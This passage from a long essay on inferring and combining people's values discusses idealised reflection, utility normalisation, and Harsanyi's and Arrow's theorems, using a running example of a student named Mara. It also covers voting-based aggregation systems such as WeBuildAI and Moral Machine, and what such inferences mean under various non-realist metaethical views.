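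He illustrates the danger with an improved version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He says the result is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain the appeal to anyone with a human brain. The present Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

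By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. That doesn't settle much, because he might also become an egoist after reading a certain novel, and think it had shown him the truth. One way to distinguish insight from brainwashing is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. This rules out an orator who can convince anyone of anything. But it also counts against love of one's home town, which a different childhood would have attached to a different town, and it doesn't rule out the novel, which works because of what it says.

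Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to look for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing left to learn from the world. But knowing all the facts doesn't settle how much weight to give simple principles over strong intuitions, or why calm judgments are better than heated ones. Another way is to borrow the standards that work in science. Simple theories may do well there because the truth is often simple, but for a non-realist there is no independent truth about value that could be simple.

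We might instead use the person's actual attitudes to choose the method of reflection. If Mara trusts what she thinks on quiet mornings, we go by what she thinks then. This seems to fit subjectivism better, but she may be as divided about methods as she is about films. It also gives her opinions about methods authority over her other attitudes without explaining why, and leaves no way for those opinions to be mistaken. Suppose she endorses a method and then learns that it would lead her to give up films. She could reasonably take this as evidence against the method.

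The remaining option is the procedure Mara would choose if she were idealised, but then we need a way to idealise her for that choice. We could require that the person who comes out of a procedure approves of it, but this is too easy to satisfy. Anyone who could brainwash Mara into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it. Adding supervisors doesn't help either. If ten copies of Mara must think about each step for a thousand years, we still have to explain why ten copies are enough and decide who checks them.

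Of the three, her actual attitudes are the best place to start, provided she can revise them when she sees where they lead. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests something similar, a series of small steps in which each improved self approves the next. The commenter thinks this works while there are obvious problems to fix, such as pressure or danger, but that it soon runs into hard questions about which idealisations are best. Even an early step can shift the balance between conflicting desires.

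Idealisers can also accept some indeterminacy. Most reasonable procedures may converge, or at least agree on a good deal, since few plausible idealised versions of anyone would devote their lives to eating bricks. Carlsmith finds this fairly persuasive, but has a further worry, which he calls passivity. Suppose Mara has full information and asks what to do. On the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. This gives her no guidance, because she already has full information and still has to make the choice herself.

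He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it, because what he would become is one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person may choose to trust, though he admits that he has no worked-out account of why such a choice would not be arbitrary. The point is still useful in practice, because calculating what Mara would want does not show whether she accepts the result.

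### Three procedures for Mara

Suppose that on three of her 15 film evenings, Mara thought the test was a week later than it was, and would have studied if we had told her the date. Correcting that mistake raises her study evenings from 5 to 8 out of 20. Now suppose we ask her on a calm morning how she would like to have spent the 20 evenings, and she says 14 on studying and 6 on films. Anyone can check the date behind the first change, but going from 8 to 14 requires trusting her morning judgment over her judgment at eight in the evening. If she agrees at eight that we should go by the morning answer, we have her own authority for trusting it. If she disagrees, the test date doesn't settle which judgment to trust.

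Nobody can simulate years of Mara's reflection, as Ku's procedure would require, but a simple model shows one thing that could go wrong. A bag starts with three balls marked "film" and one marked "study", to match her record. We draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same kind, and repeat. Each draw represents a period of reflection that makes Mara a little more likely to think about the same thing again.

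Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The share of film balls always settles eventually, but at a different level each time. If the urn starts with three film balls and one study ball, the chance that the final share of films is below x is x³. So in 0.5³ of the runs, or one in eight, Mara ends up studying on most evenings, and in about 27% she watches films on more than nine evenings in ten. If she thinks for longer, each run settles further, but the runs still end at different levels. Averaging them doesn't help, because the average is 75% films, which is where she started.

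| Verdict | False beliefs corrected | Calm hour | Model of long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films on more than 2 evenings in 20 | Yes (12) | Yes (6) | Yes in 99.9% of runs |
| Study on more than 5 evenings in 20 | Yes (8) | Yes (14) | Yes in 42% of runs |
| Study on most evenings | No (8) | Yes (14) | Yes in 12.5% of runs |

Only the first verdict is stable across all three procedures. The second holds under the two we could carry out, and the third depends on which procedure we trust. Another verdict, that she should study the night before a test she wants to pass, is stable for a different reason. It follows from her goal and the date of the test, and changes only if she gives up the goal.

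The model leaves out arguments, and good arguments might lead different runs to the same conclusion, as Smith expects. We therefore can't infer from it that real reflection would scatter, but it does show that a person's views may stop changing at one point when they could have settled elsewhere. The figures also depend on what we put in the bag. If we had started from Mara's plans, which were all to study, there would be no film balls and every run would end with no films. Economists who purify preferences also choose a starting point when they decide which decisions to discard.

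### How far to go, and what to record

Correcting a checkable false belief takes little effort and rarely requires a theory of value. If Mara has the date of the test wrong, a friend should tell her. Beyond that, how far to idealise should depend on what someone will do with the answer. A friend who books her a library seat based on her answer in a calm hour risks little, because she can leave. Enrolling her in a five-year degree because a simulated Mara would approve is much riskier, since she may have lost years by the time she objects.

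Yudkowsky suggested three warning signs for extrapolation that also work on this smaller scale. "Spread" is how unpredictable the outcome is, "muddle" is how far the extrapolated wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Mara's long reflection has a lot of spread. Galaxy Joe's machines are so distant that nobody could explain them to the person they are meant to benefit. Distance is the easiest to test on a living person, because we can explain a correction to her one step at a time and stop at the first step she doesn't accept.

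When procedures disagree, an analyst should keep the separate verdicts and note how each arose. Mara's record would list 8 evenings of study with the dates corrected and 14 in a calm hour, along with when she was asked and what she knew. No procedure produced the average, 11, though it would look more precise. The record should also list any wants that a correction removed, so that she can object. Harriet would presumably welcome the removal of her sadistic wish, but Mara might object if her evenings of rest had been classified as a bias.

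If the person can still answer, the best time to ask her again is when the verdicts differ because the procedures differ, rather than because a fact is missing. More data about Mara's evenings would not tell us whether to trust her attitudes in the morning. We should ask for her view before showing her the results, because people easily adopt an answer they are given. Then we should show her both verdicts and the reasons for each. Her reply may be partly a decision, so it could settle a question that had no answer before.

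S, the patient in a vegetative state, can't make that decision. Her family could reasonably correct for her factual mistakes about her treatment, but a long extrapolation would add assumptions that she can no longer reject. People can reduce this problem by saying, while they are well, whether they would want others to follow the wishes they expressed or the wishes they would have had with better information, if the two differ.

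## Combining the values of several people

Mara shares her living room with a flatmate who wants quiet, so even a complete account of her values would not be enough to decide how they should use the room. Suppose an analyst has inferred a utility function for each of them. The numbers in one function have no fixed relation to the numbers in the other. Anyone who wants to add the functions and choose the option with the highest total must first choose a common scale, and that choice can determine who gets the room.

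### Why the numbers cannot simply be added

Economists often use lotteries to measure a person's utilities. Take Mara's preferences tonight, and let a film be worth 1 and an empty room 0. If she is indifferent between studying in silence with her flatmate and a lottery with a 10% chance of the film and a 90% chance of the empty room, silent study is worth 0.1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind.

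However, we chose the 1 and the 0 ourselves. We could have used 60 and 50 instead, and silent study would then be worth 51. In general, pU + q describes the same preferences as U for any positive p and any q. Changing the zero point, q, adds the same amount to every option's total, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. The unit, p, matters much more, because if we measured Mara's utilities in units a tenth of the size, all her numbers would be ten times as large and she would win almost every dispute.

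*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* concludes that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Yet people make such comparisons all the time. If Mara wants to watch a film and her flatmate has a migraine, most people would say that he needs quiet more than she needs the film. They would be relying on what they know about migraines as well as on how he ranks his options.

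### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that meets three conditions must rank its options by a weighted sum. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then have the form

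W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + a constant.

If the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. The theorem does not determine how large they are. If we double all of Mara's utilities and halve her weight, W stays the same, so requiring equal weights means nothing until we choose the units of utility.

The conditions are also more disputable than they look. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might reasonably toss a coin for the room instead of giving it to Mara. If the two outcomes are equally good for the group, Harsanyi's sum ranks the coin toss no higher than either, although the toss is fairer. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. An analyst may not know whether Mara and her flatmate do, because the same choices can fit different mixtures of beliefs and values, as the two accounts of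 Mara's exam showed.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rankings that don't show how strong people's preferences are. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of at least three options into a complete and consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too, and how the group ranks x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships satisfy these conditions. In a dictatorship, the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

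Majority voting can produce inconsistent preferences even when each person's ranking is consistent. Mara ranks three options a, b, c, her flatmate ranks them b, c, a, and a friend ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Measuring how strongly people hold their preferences does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if we give each person numerical utilities but cannot compare the units between people. If we can compare them, we can add the utilities, and Arrow's result no longer applies. So under both theorems, anyone working with inferred values is missing the same information, which is how one person's units compare with another's.

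### Putting two people on one scale

One response, called normalisation, is to choose the units by a rule. Suppose there are four ways to use the living room tonight.

| Option | Mara | Flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| a: Mara watches a film | 1 | 0 |
| b: Both study in silence | 0.1 | 1 |
| c: The flatmate has the room to himself | 0 | 1 |
| d: Nobody uses the room | 0 | 0 |

Range normalisation scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. These numbers are already on that scale, so we can add them. The film totals 1.0 and silent study 1.1, so silent study wins.

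Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. The standard deviation is 0.42 for Mara and 0.50 for her flatmate. The gap between the film and silent study becomes 0.9/0.42 = 2.14 for her and 1/0.50 = 2 for him, so the film wins. Mara gains because she cares about almost nothing except one option, which makes her utilities less spread out than his, so dividing by the standard deviation increases hers more.

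Adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can reverse either verdict. In the table below, option e, lending the room to a neighbour's band, is worth 0 to Mara and −1 to her flatmate.

| Options on the list | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | Silent study, 1.1 to 1.0 | Film, gaps of 2.14 and 2.00 |
| a, b, d | Silent study, 1.1 to 1.0 | Silent study, gaps of 2.12 and 2.00 |
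| a, b, c, d, e | Film, 1.5 to 1.1 | Film, gaps of 2.30 and 1.34 |

Adding the band changes the result under range normalisation because the flatmate likes it even less than the film. His scale now runs from the band to silence, so the difference between a film and silence takes up only half of it. Another weakness of variance normalisation is that its result can depend on how many times an option is listed. Silent study wins when the list is a, b and d, but if we list silent study twice, perhaps once for each lamp they could study by, the film wins by 2.22 to 2.00. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes, among its tests for a normalisation rule, that such cloning should not change the result.

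*Statistical normalization methods* recommends avoiding some of these problems by normalising each person's values once, over all the sets of options they might face, weighted by how likely each set is. It shows that any rule of this kind that normalises again for each decision can produce cycles. In the case of the three friends, when there are only two options, both rules give everyone who has a preference a gap of the same size, so the rules reduce to majority voting, which can produce cycles. Normalising once removes the cycles, but someone then has to say which decisions Mara is likely to face.

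The paper tentatively supports variance normalisation because it follows from plausible axioms on two different definitions of "equal say". This is an argument from fairness, and it would apply even if the flatmate's migraine made the evening matter far more to him. Someone who barely minds what happens also gets an equal say, because the rule scales up their weak preferences to have the same variance as everyone else's. If we have good evidence that one person cares more, giving everyone an equal say may be wrong.

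### Preferences about other people

Armstrong's method produces a utility function for one person. To combine several, he considers the obvious approach, which is to weight each by some measure of how intense the person's preferences are, add them up and maximise the sum. He worries that many preferences concern what other people do or believe. Suppose nine neighbours each want a tenth neighbour to join their religion, with strength 2, and the tenth wants to stay out of it, with strength 10. The total is 18 for conversion and 10 against, so maximising the sum favours conversion.

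We could delete every preference about other people. That would protect the tenth neighbour, but it would also delete the wish for others to have basic rights, and most preferences about what kind of society to live in. Or we could delete only preferences for other people to suffer. Armstrong would still allow punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. He thinks people might agree to something like this if they bargained, since most care more about running their own lives than about controlling others. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy. But excluding malice would not help the tenth neighbour, because the other nine may sincerely want to save him.

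Preferences about other people are hard to separate from preferences about oneself. Armstrong asks how wanting a higher status differs from wanting others to have a lower one. The flatmate's wish for quiet raises the same problem, since we can describe it as a wish about what he hears or about what Mara does. If we delete preferences about other people, whether his wish counts depends on which description we choose.

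### Ku's centre of gravity

Ku would first idealise each person's values, then translate them into terms that refer to the same things in the world, so that "a quiet evening" means the same event in everyone's function. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she describes the last step as choosing a "center of gravity" between these functions.

A commenter pointed out that Ku's compromise ranked outcomes but didn't measure how far apart they were, so it couldn't determine whether a group should choose a middling outcome or a 50/50 chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to let the functions rank lotteries as well. That would answer the objection but bring her closer to Harsanyi's setting, where someone still has to choose the units.

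The compromise also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we treat two outcomes as the same and merge them, the distances between people's rankings change. The Borda count, a simple voting rule, has the same weakness. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe voters who split evenly between the rankings x, u, v, y, w and y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each side, x beats y by 6 points to 5, but if u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 to 2.

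In both rankings, u and v come immediately after x. They could be the same film with different subtitles, so whoever decides whether different subtitles make different outcomes also decides who wins. Ku replied that her first version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given, perhaps by the AI's own model of the world.

### A food charity that let models vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed trial of combining inferred values. The team worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers and sends volunteers to deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's dispatchers chose which organisation received each donation, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. The team wanted to build software that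 would recommend recipients, and the main question was how to balance recipients' needs against the distance volunteers had to drive.

Lee and colleagues built 23 models, one each for three of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate and how long they had gone without a donation. The researchers fitted a random-utility model to each person's answers. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors, and 13 of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their fitted models.

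Fifteen people stayed to compare their two models. They answered 50 new questions. A researcher then showed them both models without saying which was which, along with every case where the models' answers differed from each other or from the person's. Ten chose the model fitted to their answers, and five chose the rules they had written. For the 14 people whose scores *WeBuildAI* reports, the fitted models predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. The fitted models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%.

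People did not always choose the model that predicted them better. One manager of a recipient organisation preferred his written rules, which matched 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers. Watson would probably say the rules were closer to the man's values. One of the charity's staff instead chose the model fitted to her answers. Her rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her answers favoured short journeys, and she thought travel time mattered most in practice.

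Lee and colleagues conclude that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The evidence supports this for the 15 who chose between models, though they had only two options, and for many of them the fitted model was also the most recent. The other eight participants left before this stage, but their models still voted in the final system. Nobody had compared these models, about a third of the total, with the considered views of the people they represented.

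For each donation, each participant's model ranked all the available organisations, and the Borda count combined the rankings. This method treats each step down a ranking as equally important, which avoids having to choose units for utility. The participants proposed how much weight each group should have, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the vote, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were only three staff, each of their models counted for about eight times as much as a donor's. All but one of the participants wanted weights to depend on people's roles rather than give everyone an equal say.

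Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 is equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 21.6% for the models against 18.3% for the dispatchers | |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

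Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so greater equality alone would not show that the system reflected anyone's values. Stronger evidence is that the food went to poorer areas and travelled less far, as most participants wanted. But this was a simulation in which volunteers could not turn down trips and pantries could not refuse deliveries. Staff of the recipient organisations also spoke for the people who eat the food, whose own values were not modelled.

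Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned from seeing the other models that many did not. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little its staff weighted poverty and access to food, though she still called the algorithm fair.

### Averaging a million models

Noothigattu and colleagues had applied a similar idea on a far larger scale, using data from the Moral Machine website, where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. From 18 million answers, they fitted a model to each of 1.3 million people, describing each outcome by 23 features such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged the coefficients into a single model, because a car could not run a million models in an emergency.

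The averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda count over a sample of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The average is therefore a good summary of the models, but each model rests on about 14 answers, fewer than the number of coefficients. In a simulation with only ten features and 20 voters, Noothigattu and colleagues needed 30 answers per person to find the right group choice 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers to reach 92.4%. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) judged the individual models too inaccurate for its tests on the same data and used one model per country instead. The food charity's participants answered more questions and could reject a model that misdescribed them.

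Averaging also gives less influence to someone whose answers are erratic because they hesitate over whom to kill. As described earlier, the method assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so it estimates that person's preferences as weak even if they are strong.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that a minority can win a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. It considers two groups whose members agree among themselves, and represents each group's preferences as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows measures how often the groups disagree. By the paper's formula, a minority that is 30% of the population wins 28% of disputes if the groups disagree on a third of all pairs of outcomes, but only 13% if they disagree on five-sixths. This happens because the majority's arrow is longer once the arrows are weighted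 by group size, and it increasingly dominates their sum as the two point in more opposite directions.

Averaging the angles instead would place the combined arrow 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, and the minority would win exactly 30% of disputes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes an "angular mean" for combining people's scoring rules in proportion to how many people hold each.

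### Newer systems

Researchers now also use inferred models to vote on what a language model should say. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), personal reward models rank possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The experiment compared four voting rules on four juries with different mixtures of moral outlook. All four rules produced the same winner in 8 of the 12 combinations of jury and question. For the mixed jury, they produced different winners on two of the three questions. The choice of rule is most likely to matter for this jury because its members' values differ most.

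Other systems vote for people who are absent. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) learns each voter's weights on objectives such as cost and effectiveness from the options they have approved. It requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1, which normalises them by giving everyone the same total to divide among the objectives. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether digital twins can infer a person's view of policy proposals they have not evaluated, and extends the idea to political organisations.

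### How individual errors affect the group

Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise in careless answers cancels out when we combine the answers. This is true if the errors are independent. Suppose a hall of residence asks whether its 100 students would get more from a film room or a study room, and infers each student's utility difference with the standard error we found for Mara, 0.52. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.052.

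Averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares. Suppose the students on average favour the study room by 0.2, but the analyst uses evening choices, which overstate each student's liking for films by 0.5. The analyst would then estimate that the students favour films by 0.3, nearly six standard errors from zero. Adding more students would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Digital twins could cause the same problem, because they tend to resemble one another more than the people they represent do.

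A predictor can also be fairly accurate about individuals but badly wrong about the group. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) studies online consultations in which each participant votes on only a few proposals and software predicts the rest. In one illustration, the software gets 75% of the missing votes right, but approval of one popular proposal falls from 80% to 40% because the errors on that proposal mostly go in one direction.

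Checking that the software is equally accurate for every group would not show whether it preserves the disagreements between them. If one group supports a proposal and another opposes it, predicting 50% support in both is equally wrong for each and hides their disagreement. Lequeu and colleagues compared prediction methods on four consultations with about 90,000 participants and a million votes, and found that methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the pattern of agreement and disagreement.

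Some methods of combining rankings can reduce certain kinds of error. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it copes well with noisy estimates. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that when votes are randomly corrupted, the Borda count preserves the election result better than any other method in a broad class. The paper derives this for three candidates when the corruption is nearly total. This tolerance of noise does not help with a bias that pushes everyone's ranking the same way.

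Normalisation can give too little weight to people we know little about. Random error makes someone's estimated utilities look more spread out than they are, so variance normalisation shrinks them too much. If the error is as large as the real variation, the person's real preferences count for about 71% of what they should. A flatmate who had lived with Mara for a week would therefore have less influence than one whose habits the analyst had recorded for a year.

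### Reasons to misreport

People may also distort the evidence on purpose. Under range normalisation, Mara lost the room by 1.1 to 1.0. If she had claimed that silent study was worth nothing to her, the result would have been a tie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that does not use chance, can select any of three or more options and is not a dictatorship will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting their preferences.

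Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly exploit their system, since each participant's model votes on many decisions that nobody can foresee, but they acknowledge that this needs testing. Feffer and colleagues' model gives some reason for doubt. It also applies each person's report to many unpredictable decisions, yet people can still gain by misreporting. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its true preferences. In some cases the two sides never settle on a stable pair of reports, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute. However, the model assumes that each side acts as a bloc and knows what the other will report, which seems unlikely for 23 people who answered questions separately. It also concerns averages rather than the Borda count, though the Borda count can reward misreporting too.

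We could remove the incentive to lie by picking one person at random for each decision and following their model. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average. But an option that everyone finds acceptable would lose whenever it was nobody's favourite, and one person with extreme views could occasionally decide for everyone. Rules based on medians are also harder to manipulate than averages, because someone whose view is already above or below the median can't move the median by exaggerating.

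Behaviour is harder to fake than answers. To mislead an analyst who observes how she spends her evenings, Mara would have to sit through films she didn't want to see.

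## What the result means on each non-realist view

Suppose the analyst correctly concludes that Mara values learning more than films and would stand by this on reflection. We would then know something about her psychology. Whether we would also know that she would do better to study depends on what that claim means and what could make it true, and non-realists disagree about both.

### Subjectivism and relativism

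For a subjectivist, the finding settles the question when Mara asks it. If "studying is better" means that the speaker values studying more, the sentence is true when Mara says it, but false when her flatmate says it if he values films more. He could truly say "films are better" without contradicting her. Many philosophers count this against subjectivism, because people who argue about what is worthwhile do seem to disagree.

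James Dreier, who proposed "speaker relativism" in 1990, compares "good" to "I". Everyone follows the same rule for using "I", but the person it refers to depends on who is speaking. Dreier argues that what "good" refers to likewise depends on the speaker's motivating attitudes. If he is right, then when a friend says "Mara would do better to study", the friend's attitudes, not Mara's, determine whether this is true. An account of Mara's values establishes only that studying is better relative to Mara, which anyone can truly say, so the result has to include that qualifier.

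Gilbert Harman thought that some moral judgements depend on the agent as well as the speaker. In 1975 he described a contented professional killer, brought up to respect members of his criminal "family" and despise everyone else, whose next job is to murder a bank manager. Harman argued that we can condemn the killer but misuse language if we say he ought not to do it, because that implies he would recognise reasons not to. On this view, an account of Mara's values shows which advice can apply to her. For example, a friend can tell her that she ought to study, since she already cares about learning.

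A relativist can be a realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties because that is how the universe objectively is. A relativist is a non-realist only if they think attitudes or practices make the relative claims true.

### Humean constructivism

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that we should define constructivism not by a procedure but by its starting point, the standpoint of a creature that already values some things. On this view, a claim about Mara's reasons is true if it follows from her values and the ordinary facts, whether or not she has noticed. An account of her values therefore supplies premises, and we still have to work out what reasons follow from them.

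Suppose Mara wants to become good at statistics and can't do so without working through problems. Street thinks that valuing an end partly consists in seeing some reason to take the steps you know it requires. If Mara said she valued the skill but saw no reason at all to work through problems, we would doubt that she valued it. So Mara has a reason to work through them, and if she denies this, she is wrong by the standard of her own values. A simple subjectivist could say only that her attitudes conflict.

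The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) says constructivism is appealing because it promises normative truths that are independent of our actual judgements but still have authority over us. Constructivists disagree about how much of this their view can provide. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think that some reasons follow from valuing anything at all, whereas Humeans such as Street think that reasons follow only from what a particular person happens to value. On the philosopher Walden's account of the dispute, Humeans find no grounds for saying that someone who doesn't care about a pain has a reason to ease it. If the Kantians are right, we could know some of Mara's reasons before learning anything about her, but if the Humeans are right, we need an account of her values to know any of them.

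That account may contain contradictions, which are a particular problem for a constructivist. In ordinary logic, everything follows from contradictory premises, so if Mara's attitudes conflict, we need a rule for which one takes priority. We could favour the more deeply held attitude, but then we need weights like those in Armstrong's synthesis, and Mara's standpoint may not determine them.

### Expressivism

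Expressivists hold that "studying is better" expresses an attitude rather than reporting one, so they can accept everything in the account of Mara and still regard the question of what she should do as open. Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats a judgement about what someone ought to do as a plan for what to do in that person's position, with all of that person's attitudes. A friend who knows exactly what Mara values can still plan to watch the film if in her position. The friend and Mara then disagree about what to do, though they agree on every fact about her.

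Expressivism also explains why deferring to such an account seems odd. The encyclopedia notes that people readily defer to experts about plate tectonics but are uneasy about adopting a moral view on an expert's word. Suppose Mara reads the analyst's account and says, "Apparently learning matters most, though I can't see why." She has reported a finding about herself, but she doesn't sound like someone who values learning. On an expressivist view, endorsing the finding is a further step that she has to take herself, however accurate the account is. A realist might explain the same unease by saying that it is hard to tell who the moral experts are.

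Expressivism has well-known problems. One is the Frege–Geach problem. Someone who says "If studying is better, Mara should cancel her film subscription" expresses no preference for studying, so expressivists need to explain what the first clause contributes. In his work on quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show that expressivists may speak of moral truth and facts, and may even say that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. According to the encyclopedia, the more of this language quasi-realists adopt, the harder it is to say how they differ from realists.

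They also have to explain how a person's values could be mistaken. Blackburn answers, roughly, that I may be wrong to hold an attitude if some improvement in my outlook would lead me to give it up. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this would make my own attitudes immune to error if they would survive every improvement, but not your equally stable ones. Blackburn rejects this conclusion, but if Egan is right, Mara would have to regard her most stable values as beyond error while allowing that her flatmate's equally stable values might be mistaken.

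### Error theory

John Mackie, who named error theory in 1977, would treat the account as a description of Mara's psychology. He could accept that she values learning, but he would call "learning is good" untrue if it attributes a value that holds independently of anyone's attitudes. The same applies to "films are better". An error theorist who says that skipping study isn't wrong doesn't mean that it is permissible, since permissibility is also a moral property.

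The account can still guide action. Mackie mainly argued against reasons that hold whatever a person's desires or purposes are. An error theorist who accepts reasons that depend on a person's ends can tell Mara that she has a reason to study because she wants to pass. A more thorough error theorist, who denies even those reasons, can predict that she will be glad tomorrow if she studies tonight. Mara may act on that prediction simply because she wants to be glad.

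Error theorists also disagree about what to do with evaluative talk. Fictionalists would let Mara carry on saying that learning is good, much as people talk about characters in a novel, while abolitionists would have her mostly stop. Lewis thought that part of the dispute between error theorists and their opponents had no answer. He wrote that Mackie is right strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that loosely speaking we can give the name "value" to something that deserves it imperfectly, such as what people are disposed to value. He considered the choice between the two ways of speaking mainly a matter of temperament. If so, an error theorist and a follower of Lewis could agree on every fact about Mara and disagree only about whether any of them are facts about value.

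### The premises behind the account

All four views take the account of Mara's values as given, but the analyst needed premises that her behaviour could not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann compared this need to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". Spizzirri (2026) uses Hume more broadly in *The Specification Trap*. Someone who picks option A over B may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system that records the choice. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Spizzirri concludes that records of behaviour cannot determine what people ought to choose.

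This argument combines two gaps, one between what Mara does and what she values, and another between what she values and what she ought to do. Hume described the second. Whether she acted on a commitment or a whim is a psychological question, so failing to answer it from her choices is an instance of the first. A subjectivist closes the second gap by definition, since on that view what is valuable relative to Mara just is what she values. The first gap remains, because the analyst still has to decide which of her attitudes count as valuing.

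Assuming that Mara has a utility function, and using her behaviour only to estimate it, moves the problem of the first gap into the assumption, which Spizzirri rightly calls "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". This still has a benefit, because once an analyst writes down the premise that closeness in time is no reason to care more about something, Mara can see it and reject it.

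Spizzirri also holds that the assumption is false, citing Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Keeping the goods on separate scales only postpones the difficulty, because Mara still has to do one thing at eight o'clock. A program choosing for her would have to weight the goods, pick arbitrarily or ask her. Spizzirri objects that asking doesn't scale to every decision a powerful system makes, but it is practical for one person's choice about one evening.

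The need for premises is more awkward for an error theorist. The account of Mara depends on the premise that "giving in to temptation is a mistake", which is untrue on this view if it is an evaluative claim. An error theorist can avoid the problem by saying instead that giving in is a mistake by Mara's own standards. Other non-realists can use this wording too, and the analyst can look for evidence of those standards, such as whether she regrets the 15 evenings. An expressivist who leaves out "by Mara's own standards" has to accept that part of the account expresses the analyst's attitude towards temptation.

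Spizzirri mainly argues against accounts that people fix and then stop revising. One example is a system trained to obtain users' consent. If users grow attached to it, they may agree to things they would never have accepted from a stranger, and "consent" could then mean explicit approval or approval free from that influence. The original record of what users valued doesn't settle which they meant, because the question had not come up. A realist could say that one of the two was what mattered all along, but a non-realist has to ask the users again, and their attitudes may have changed because of the same attachment that makes us doubt their approval.

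### Whether the values are found or made

One reader of Armstrong's agenda denied that any "actual preferences" remain once we have chosen a procedure and a model of the person. The reader argued that a human is a collection of atoms, which has preferences only when someone describes it at a coarser level, and that this description belongs to a particular model. The reader thought the task had always been to model people as they want us to model them.

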